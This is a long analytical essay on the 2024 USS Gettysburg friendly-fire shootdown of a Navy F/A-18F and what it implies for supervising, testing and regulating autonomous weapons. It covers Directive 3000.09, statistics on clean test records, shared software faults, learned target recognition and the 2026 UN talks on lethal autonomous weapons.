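Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile brought down a jet whose two crew members had just ejected, and the second narrowly missed. The ship's captain decided to fire, believing that the jets were cruise missiles launched by Houthi forces in Yemen.

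The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and enough time to prevent the accident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Speed therefore explains much less here than it might in a Phalanx accident, where the operator may have only two seconds to act.

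### How the crew lost track of the jets

*Gettysburg* ran air defence for the strike group. It was the most advanced working ship of its class after a modernisation that improved its air defence equipment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A*.

But the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's strike group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that before the deployment, the Navy had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. A strike group official told investigators that two days left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

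*Gettysburg* reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later *Truman* launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when they would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. According to Air Force Times, the air wing's air defence briefing had not reached every unit, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it.

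The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

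When the jets began to return, several things went wrong at about the same time:

- A new watch was taking over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The new operators did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).
- *Gettysburg*'s helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the main air search radar until shortly before the ship fired.
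- An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane that might have supplied a second view, had trouble with its own radar.
- Some radio messages about the returning aircraft went unacknowledged.

Crew members described several intermittent faults in the IFF. Old replies stayed on the screen, replies in Mode 5 (a newer encrypted form of IFF) failed to appear, and the system did not always match replies to the tracks that ships shared over another network. An operator will probably notice if an interrogator fails completely, because no aircraft answers, but when it misses only some replies, each silent contact looks like a separate unknown aircraft.

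Link 16 had also been unreliable for weeks. That evening it failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9, more than two hours before *Gettysburg* first fired at 11.25 p.m. (Air Force Times gives the times in GMT.) So that outage can't by itself explain why the jets had no friendly label. Investigators also listed a problem with the position reports that Link 16 carries, which seems more relevant.

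The reduced radar cover may have mattered because it left a gap in each track. A jet flying at 130 metres per second covers 39 km in five minutes, so it could already be close when full coverage returned. An operator who first saw it then would see only a fast contact, without the earlier track from Yemen that would have given some reason to think it was coming home. None of the press accounts gives the length of the gap, so this is a guess about how the jets looked to the operators.

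The two jets appeared as "unknown", and people on *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. That belief was probably as harmful as the IFF fault. The earlier formula gives the chance that a silent contact is a friend as $Nf/(Nf+M)$, where $N$ is the number of friends in the air, $f$ is the share of friendly replies that fail, and $M$ is the number of missiles. A crew that trusts its IFF assumes that $f$ is close to zero. If the crew believes that all friendly aircraft have landed, it assumes that $N$ is zero, and the chance is then zero however often the IFF fails. Telling the new watch about the fault would have saved the jets only if someone had also told them that the jets were still in the air.

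### Two missiles and a shout

The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators there had been no warning before the shot, according to Business Insider.

*Gettysburg* fired at the second jet 92 seconds after firing at the first, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The second jet's pilot had seen the missile fired at the first jet explode. He switched on the afterburners and was about to eject when he saw the motor of the missile fired at him burn out. The missile passed about 100 feet (30 metres) from his jet and fell into the sea.

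The crew also targeted a third jet. Someone on board *Gettysburg* yelled "abort", and the ship did not fire.

### Almost five minutes without an order

At 11.25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer became the first member of its staff to see that something was wrong, after noticing friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as an enemy missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word began to spread of a possible "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire. But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who runs the watch for the commander's staff, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement.

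No press account includes that officer's own explanation, but the findings suggest some reasons. People were confused about what *Gettysburg* was firing at, and since real missiles had come in that night, a wrong order to stop could have let one through. The carrier and the cruiser were giving the aircrews conflicting information. According to TWZ, some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or never heard them.

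Investigators put much of the blame on a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake, and insisting until someone deals with it. They also criticised how informally people communicated. People seem to have passed the suspicion on as news, and each could assume that someone more senior would turn it into an order.

The first minute and a half mattered more than the five minutes that stand out most in the investigation. Nobody outside *Gettysburg* could have done much for the first jet once the missile was in the air. To prevent the second launch, a stop order had to arrive within 92 seconds of the first. If the first missile took 30 seconds to reach its target, and nobody on the carrier realised what had happened until then, 62 seconds remained. If it then took 20 seconds to tell the officer in charge, 15 for the officer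 to decide and 15 to reach the cruiser's captain by radio, the order would arrive with 12 seconds to spare. If someone talked over the radio call and the officer had to repeat it, the order would probably be too late.

The investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, which implies they thought there had been time to do so. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that senior officers are obliged to override an order that could be wrong or dangerous.

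The wording of the order also matters. In US air defence doctrine, "cease fire" stops new shots but lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it also requires the crew to destroy missiles in flight if they can. After the second launch, a "cease fire" order would have protected the third jet but not the second.

The shout of "abort" worked better than anything the strike group's staff did. Whoever shouted was close to the people about to fire and didn't need to identify the contact or get anyone's permission. A crew can practise this, though aborting is dangerous when the contact really is a missile.

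### The verdict on the captain

The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. Task & Purpose and The Washington Times both quote the report this way, but TWZ prints "neither responsible nor prudent". That is probably a slip, since Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) and The Aviationist also have "reasonable". The difference is small, but "responsible" sounds more like a judgement of the captain's character than of his decision given the information he had.

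The report also described him as having "low situational awareness" and said his team could not help him regain it. Captain Justin Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Some outlets report that the Navy relieved him, which can sound like a dismissal, but The Washington Times says he left at the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published what discipline anyone received.

### What the automated systems contributed

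U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's public summary, attributes the accident to too little training together, too little forceful backup and poor cohesion. It doesn't mention equipment, and The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed. This is hard to reconcile with the report itself, in which the investigators count deficiencies in the ship's IFF and in its Link 16 position reports among the circumstances when they judge the captain. They also fault him for not having understood and dealt with these problems.

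None of the published accounts suggests that *Gettysburg*'s Aegis system chose the targets or launched by itself. In the 2003 Patriot accidents, software labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. On *Gettysburg*, according to the published findings, the equipment failed to show that the jets were friendly, and the crew then decided that two unknown contacts were missiles. The crew made the bigger mistake, but they would have been much less likely to make it if the screen had shown two friendly symbols.

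Investigators also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. Many of the crew knew that the IFF was unreliable, but an operator may still trust a display that reads "unknown", because a missing reply doesn't look like a malfunction. In this case "unknown" could mean that the aircraft had not answered, or that it had answered and the ship had lost the reply.

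The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown *Gettysburg*'s crew that the aircraft were friendly. The published accounts don't list them, but the carrier was expecting the jets, and its crew could count how many had landed without relying on *Gettysburg*'s IFF.

### What the Navy changed

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the accident on correcting faults in Aegis. The money was for the whole fleet, because engineers found that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The fighting around the Red Sea, which involved more than 30 American warships, had exposed several software faults. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare.

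The software work should make this particular failure less likely, but it will do less to protect against undiscovered faults. To handle those, a ship needs a crew that notices when its equipment is wrong. It's difficult to judge whether the 15 initiatives will produce such a crew, because the press accounts don't describe their content or results.

At the handover between watches, the outgoing operators could give the new watch a written list of what is broken and the number of friendly aircraft still in the air. The new watch could then test the IFF on an aircraft whose identity is certain, such as the ship's own helicopter. The test takes a minute or two, but one successful reply would not rule out an intermittent fault.

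Someone also has to assess the combined risk of the faults. A ship can manage with poor IFF if its data link works, or with reduced radar cover if a radar plane is covering the area. On 21 December, all four were impaired or unavailable to *Gettysburg*. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk in the strike group. A commander who had done so might have kept the jets away from the cruiser until its radar was back at full coverage, or had another ship confirm each contact before *Gettysburg* could fire.

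### Experiments on trust and attention

Some of what happened on *Gettysburg* resembles what psychologists have found in experiments. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people in all. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, and then had to say how one of them had been marked. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but after bad advice they were right only about half the time.

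The participants were not sailors, and they saw each image so briefly that deferring to an adviser they thought competent was not foolish. But a crew looking at symbols at night is in a similar position, with weak evidence of their own and a machine that appears to have better information.

People also check a machine less when it has performed consistently. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to step in when the system missed an engine fault. They caught 33 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

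*Gettysburg*'s IFF behaved like the automation with changing reliability, so from this experiment one would expect the crew to be suspicious of it. The difference is probably that the volunteers could check the automation against the gauges. The new watch on *Gettysburg* had not seen the earlier failures, and when a contact did not reply, operators could not tell whether IFF was failing again. The finding about workload fits better, because the watch was dealing with a helicopter landing, a handover and the end of an attack.

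The classic experiment on vigilance is older still. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter over the next hour and a half. This is a good model of a Patriot crew on a quiet night, waiting for a track that rarely appears. It fits *Gettysburg* less well, because the crew had just spent hours under attack. Some of them had been on duty for more than nine hours, according to WHRO, so tiredness is a better explanation than boredom.

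Fatigue and boredom call for different remedies. A navy can reduce fatigue by adding people or shortening watches, but shorter watches mean more handovers, and *Gettysburg* also had trouble with a handover. Extra tasks may keep a bored operator awake, but Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that the added work could also make the operator worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

### Does a supervisor make an automatic weapon safe?

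Militaries often defend automatic weapons by saying that an operator is watching and can stop them. This argument has some merit. A person stopped the shot at the third jet, and no published account mentions an automatic check that would have prevented it. People can also know things that a weapon's sensors don't measure, such as how many aircraft have yet to land.

A supervisor can catch an error only with enough time, some evidence from a source other than the faulty one, an idea of how the system fails, and a stop order that reaches the weapon. *Gettysburg*'s crew had the time and could have obtained the evidence, but they lacked a working knowledge of the fault, and the stop order did not come in time for the first two jets. An operator watching a Phalanx may not have enough time to stop it, even with a perfect understanding of the gun and a stop button at hand.

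Shared information is the hardest of these to fix. Suppose an operator stops nine out of ten wrong engagements in training, where the instructor makes the system misidentify a target while the other displays stay correct. That rate is a poor guide to how the operator will perform when the displays are wrong for the same reason as the weapon. The operator may then accept the weapon's misidentification in good faith nearly every time.

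A supervisor can also stop the weapon when it is right. Suppose that, over a campaign, an automatic system would fire at $M$ missiles and, by mistake, at $F$ friendly jets. The supervisor stops a share $s$ of the mistaken shots and a share $h$ of the correct ones. Using the earlier figures of $D_s$ deaths when a missile hits the ship and $D_f$ when the ship shoots down a jet, and assuming that every missile the supervisor spares gets through, the supervisor saves lives on balance when

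$$s\,F\,D_f > h\,M\,D_s$$

Suppose a missile hit kills 37 people, shooting down a friendly jet kills 2, and the supervisor wrongly stops 2 per cent of the shots at missiles. A supervisor who catches 82 per cent of the mistakes, the better rate in the experiment with the engine gauges, saves lives overall if the system would fire at more than about 0.45 friendly jets for every missile. For a supervisor who catches 33 per cent, the threshold is about 1.1. During a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, even a good supervisor could lose more lives than he or she saves. On the night of the *Gettysburg* accident, the strike group shot down two cruise missiles while its cruiser targeted three friendly jets. That is 1.5 jets per missile, so by this rough measure even the weaker supervisor would have been worth having.

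The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that the person in charge starts the mistaken engagement, as happened on *Gettysburg*, and on *Vincennes* in 1988. Putting a person in charge of firing prevents a weapon from firing at a friend by itself, but it adds accidents of this kind. Nobody has published the figures needed to say which kind of accident is more common for the same weapon in the same conditions.

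A supervisor does not always make an automatic weapon safe. Supervision helps most with decisions that a person can make slowly. An operator can do little during an engagement that lasts a few seconds, but an hour earlier can find out which aircraft are still in the air and what is broken, and can take the weapon out of automatic mode before the jets return.

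## Testing and approving an autonomous weapon

Officials who decide whether to put an autonomous weapon into service usually have months or years, so they can make checks that a crew under attack has no time for. The main US rules for these checks are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator might do this by approving a launch, but the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might do it by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then fires by itself.

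Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group, criticised the Pentagon for leaving this phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The ambiguity has a practical use, since requiring a person to approve every shot would make Phalanx nearly useless against a supersonic missile. But testers can't fail a weapon for allowing too little human judgment if nobody has set a minimum.

The directive's rules on testing are more definite. Developers must check the hardware and software rigorously, then test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The results must give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the area and time the commander intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. So the directive already treats an engagement envelope as something developers must demonstrate.

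An unintended engagement is the use of force against persons or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, including friendly craft. Under the directive, developers must make it unlikely that the weapon will fail in a way that could cause one, and must limit the damage if it does. The worse the possible consequences, the more care they must put into safety features and controls. A trained operator must be able to see what the weapon is doing and switch its functions on and off.

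Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this review but must still pass the tests. To qualify, a weapon must protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, and it must select equipment, such as missiles and aircraft, as its targets. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

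Phalanx and Patriot seem to fit the exemption. The exemption makes some sense, because militaries have used both systems for decades and know them better than a new design. But the two systems have also shot down several friendly aircraft in that time, so familiarity is a weak reason to skip a review. It is also hard to judge how much the review adds, because in 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had been through it.

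The operating mode complicates approval too. Tan points out in Just Security that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could change how such a weapon fires by changing an order, without altering anything the testers examined.

### Changes made and proposed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the new version had not appeared by late that month. The 2023 version was therefore probably still in force in early December. It's hard to be certain because the Pentagon doesn't always publish such changes. In April it revised its targeting doctrine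 without telling the public, NDTV reported.

Congress may also put some of these rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add specific features that a weapon must have:

- An operator can supervise the weapon, intervene and end an engagement.
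- A fail-safe lets a person take manual control.
- The weapon keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom and mainly requires it to update the directive. According to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, the two chambers were still negotiating a joint bill.

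The Senate bill would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office. In its budget request the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress passed both, the office would have to carry out more checks with a third of the money.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability $p$ of wrongly engaging each friendly aircraft that flies past it. The chance that $n$ aircraft pass without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record becomes hard to believe, by the usual 95 per cent standard, once that chance falls below 5 per cent. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record therefore satisfies

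$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 friendly passes without a wrong engagement, the failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean 100 wrong engagements in 10,000 friendly flights.

| Clean passes | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Wrong engagements in 10,000 friendly flights |
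|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The limits matter because an acceptable rate is so small. In 2003, Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights, a rate high enough that the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new system does better, testers would need 60,000 passes without a wrong engagement. The coalition flew only about 41,000 sorties within reach of Patriots in the whole campaign. Even if Patriots had shot down none of those aircraft, the record would have been compatible with one wrong engagement in about 14,000 flights.

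The formula also assumes that the passes are independent and resemble real operations. If one jet flies the same route 300 times on a clear afternoon with a working transponder, the testers learn very little about how the weapon would behave in other conditions.

Simulation can supply millions of passes cheaply and is a good way to find mistakes in a program's logic. But a simulated radar has only the faults that somebody put into it. The designers of the first Phalanx radar probably would not have simulated a helicopter whose rotor blades gave a false speed, because if they had known about the problem, they could have fixed it.

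Engineers don't have to rely on counting passes alone. If a switch physically cuts the firing circuit when the gun points into a barred sector, they can inspect the switch and understand why it works, so they don't need 60,000 passes to trust it. The arithmetic applies most strongly to parts they can't check this way, such as a radar's response to an unusual echo.

### Why tests leave out rare combinations

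Many of the accidents happened only because several things went wrong together. *Gettysburg* had a faulty IFF, an unreliable data link, reduced radar cover and a new watch. If four such conditions each occur independently on one flight in ten, all four coincide on one flight in 10,000. A trial of 300 randomly chosen flights would then have a 97 per cent chance of missing that combination.

The real chance is probably worse, because test staff try to prevent such conditions. If the IFF fails while live missiles and crewed aircraft are on the range, a safety officer should stop the test. That is the right decision, but it means the results cover only a weapon whose IFF works.

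Testers can instead create a bad combination on purpose, using real aircraft and a weapon that can't fire, much as a Harrier once made a mock attack on a ship with an unloaded Phalanx. Suppose a combination occurs on a share $c$ of flights, and the weapon comes through $m$ trials of it without a mistake. At the same 95 per cent confidence, that combination adds no more than about

$$\frac{3c}{m}$$

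to the overall failure rate. With $c$ at one in 10,000 and 300 clean trials, this is one in a million. The same 300 trials on ordinary flights would have shown only that the rate was below one in a hundred.

The method works only for combinations of faults that somebody has thought of. Twenty possible faults can occur in 190 pairs and 4,845 sets of four, so testers have to choose which to test. Accident reports help them choose, but reports of near-misses would help more because near-misses are much more common. The Senate's proposed repository is therefore one of the more useful ideas in the bill, provided crews report incidents that embarrass them.

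### When the software changes

A test result applies to the version of the program that ran during the test. If an update changes how the system classifies tracks, perhaps none of 3,000 earlier passes still count. If it only changes the colour of a symbol on the screen, they probably still count, although the new colour might affect how quickly an operator notices a friendly track.

Directive 3000.09 calls for regression tests after a change, which repeat earlier tests to check that the critical safety features still work. These can reveal that a new version has lost something the old one could do, but not that it makes a new mistake in a situation no earlier test covered. If a developer releases an update every month and runs 300 clean passes on each, the evidence can never put the upper limit on the current version's failure rate below 1 per cent, however long the programme lasts, unless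 engineers can show that results from older versions still apply.

Pressure to field weapons quickly makes this harder. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". Officials must issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system. (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, so some details may differ.)

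There is a good case for the memorandum, because repeating another service's paperwork does not protect soldiers from drone attacks. But somebody has to decide whether a software change is material before running the tests that would show whether it is. "Low risk" also means little without the number of trials, since 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 10 per cent. An interim approval would be safer if it limited where crews may use the system and required them to record every friendly craft they met while using it.

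Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September also requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must record which models and versions they used. A careful reviewer will find some mistakes this way. But Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were wrong because of what was flying over Kuwait, so they could have looked sensible to someone reviewing only the criteria.

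### The same error in every weapon

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), his commentary on the revised version. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that autonomous weapons can fail on a scale that people rarely do. One soldier may avoid a mistake that another makes in the same position, but weapons with identical software tend to respond to the same conditions in the same way, so an error in one is probably present in all of them. Each may go on attacking the wrong targets until a person stops it or it runs out of ammunition.

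A software fault shared by many weapons can make them all fail at once. Suppose an army has 100 batteries, and each crew wrongly engages a friendly aircraft once in 1,000 days, independently of the others. The army then has one such accident about every ten days. Now suppose the crews never make mistakes, but all 100 batteries share a software fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes each battery fire on a friendly aircraft. The average number of accidents is the same, but the army goes almost three years without one and then attacks 100 friendly aircraft in a day.

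Shared software makes accidents happen together, after a long quiet period in which everyone learns to trust the system, even if it does not cause more of them on average. An army might not be able to go on fighting after losing a hundred aircraft at once, whereas it can learn from accidents that happen one at a time, every ten days.

The reply to Scharre is that an army can also correct machines everywhere at once. After two F-15 pilots shot down American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the Air Force had to teach each of its other pilots to recognise a Black Hawk, and some would forget. Engineers need to correct a program only once. Stopping the weapons also helps more when they share a fault. If 100 batteries would each shoot down one friendly aircraft, and a commander halts them all after the tenth loss, 90 aircraft survive. Halting 100 independent crews after one accident would prevent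 very few others.

All of this depends on somebody recognising the error, and engineers found the cruiser's IFF fault on other ships only after the *Gettysburg* accident. A correction can also cause a new accident. According to Hawley, the order that put Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss helped cause the loss of Nathan White's F/A-18.

Scharre's argument seems stronger than the reply until someone finds the fault, and weaker afterwards. An army can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it in a few batteries first. If it starts with five out of 100, a new fault can affect only those five. But a month's trial has only about a 3 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears on one day in 1,000, and meanwhile the other 95 batteries keep the faults the update was meant to remove. A tested way to halt every weapon at once would probably do more good, because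 it works even when nobody knows what is wrong.

### Searching for a learned category

Phalanx waits for something to approach the ship, whereas a search drone flies to an area, looks for a kind of target and attacks when it finds one. The drone's envelope consists of the area, a time limit and a category such as "tank" or "attack drone". If the drone uses a trained model to recognise targets, nobody has written down exactly which objects the category includes.

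To train such a model, engineers show it thousands of labeled images. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The finished model gives each new image a score, and the drone attacks if the score is above a threshold. The engineers choose the images and the threshold, but they never write a rule such as "two tracks and a turret". The model may have learned to rely on something else, such as the camera angle or the snow behind the tank.

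In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force told Defense One about an experimental program that had learned to recognise a missile from images taken at one angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor at a steeper angle, it was right only about a quarter of the time, but its confidence remained very high. Testing it on more images from the original angle would not have revealed the problem.

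This also makes accidents harder to explain. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss could identify Patriot's criteria as too broad and describe better ones. After an accident with a learned model, investigators can reproduce the failure by replaying the images, if the weapon recorded them, but they may not find a limit that someone should have set differently.

For friendly forces, the biggest problem is that a category usually describes a type of object and not whose it is. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and both fly some of the same commercial drones. An interceptor trained on pictures of an attack drone may meet a friendly drone that looks identical and carries no transponder. Suppose $F$ friendly vehicles and $E$ enemy ones are in the search area, and the model accepts a friendly vehicle as a target with probability $a$ and an enemy one with probability $b$. If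 the drone is equally likely to come across any of them first, the chance that it attacks a friend is

$$\frac{F a}{F a + E b}$$

Suppose a friendly unit with 50 vehicles strays into an area with 10 enemy tanks, and the model accepts 90 per cent of enemy tanks.

| Situation | Friendly vehicles accepted | Chance that the target is a friend |
|---|---|---|
| The friendly vehicles look quite different | 2% | 10% |
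| The same, but only one enemy tank remains | 2% | 53% |
| Both sides drive the same tank | 90% | 83% |

A better model would help in the first two cases. In the last case, the chance would still be 83 per cent even if the model recognised every tank perfectly. The main protection is keeping friendly vehicles out of the area, which is why the limits on area and time matter so much.

A commander who sends the drone has to know about every friendly vehicle that could reach the area before the search ends. If the area has radius $r$, the search lasts for time $t$ and friendly vehicles move at up to speed $v$, that means knowing about everything within a distance

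$$r + v\,t$$

of its centre. With a 3 km radius and vehicles that travel at 40 km/h, a 20-minute search requires the commander to know about friendly vehicles up to 16 km away. A two-hour search makes it 83 km, which is far more than one local commander is likely to know. Time limits therefore protect friendly forces even if the weapon works perfectly, because the commander's information gets old.

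Jamming can also shift the search area. If an enemy interferes with satellite navigation and the drone's estimate of its position is wrong by 2 km, the area it searches will be shifted 2 km from the one the commander set, but its computer will still record that it stayed inside the boundary.

### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that militaries have used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Activists say that armed drones have also struck targets independently in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). NDTV reported that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement is hard to reconcile with Phalanx's automatic mode, unless the official didn't count its programmed rules as AI.

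None of these accounts gives both how many friendly craft the weapons encountered and how many they attacked. The best-documented friendly-fire cases of 2026, in Kuwait and over Hormuz, don't provide these figures either, because the suspected shooter in each was a pilot rather than a trained model.

Militaries probably hold much better evidence from their own trials. But a result with no failures should not persuade a sceptic if outsiders cannot examine it. To judge it, the sceptic would need to know the number of trials, the conditions and the software version.

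### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement. Russia and the United States had insisted on changes, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to predictability, reliability and traceability among the deletions. The two countries also removed a provision that people should review AI-identified military targets before an attack, according to a Washington Post report summarised by IANS. The text still affirms that complying with international law requires human control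 and judgment.

A review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which delayed the agenda from the start, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Early on 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said states would first write a text and then decide whether some or all of it should be binding, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

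### Which states want binding rules

Most states want negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters, 70 of them members of the convention. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained.

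Russia argued at a preparatory meeting that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that they could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. Its remarks are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also says that existing law is enough. Turkey accepted the experts' report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

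Israel made a narrower argument about when human judgment takes place. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that once a person has chosen the specific target, the critical decision has already been made, so the text should not refer to the moment of engagement. This argument fits a missile that a commander sends at one particular ship better than it fits a drone that searches for anything resembling a tank, because the drone picks the specific target from a category the commander has chosen.

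Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiations. Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. China supports developing rules within the convention but wants a mandate that everyone can accept, which in practice leaves the decision to the states most opposed. Britain also wants the work to stay in the convention and have broad support.

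As opponents of a treaty point out, an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from soldiers is already illegal, whatever weapon is used. But under that rule, one government could limit a drone's search to ten minutes while another allows ten hours. A treaty would be most useful if it narrowed that range, and a text vague enough for everyone to sign may not narrow it.

### Limits that could work as legal envelopes

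The most concrete proposals are in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, even if a person has set the parameters. Phalanx in automatic mode would fit this, though the draft leaves room for states to exclude some types. Under the draft, states should limit four things, each of which corresponds to part of an engagement envelope.

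| Proposed limit | What has to work | How a friendly craft could still be hit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon's estimate of its own position | Jamming shifts the estimate |
| Duration | A clock | The friend arrives before time runs out |
| Number of engagements | A counter | The friend is the first target |
| Types of target | Recognition | The friend has the same type of craft |

The limits on area, duration and number of engagements are the easiest to turn into law, because an investigator can compare what the commander set with what the weapon did. Limiting the number of engagements also partly addresses Scharre's worry, since a weapon that may attack only once can't repeat its error. This helps less across a whole force, because 500 drones limited to one attack each could still make 500 mistakes.

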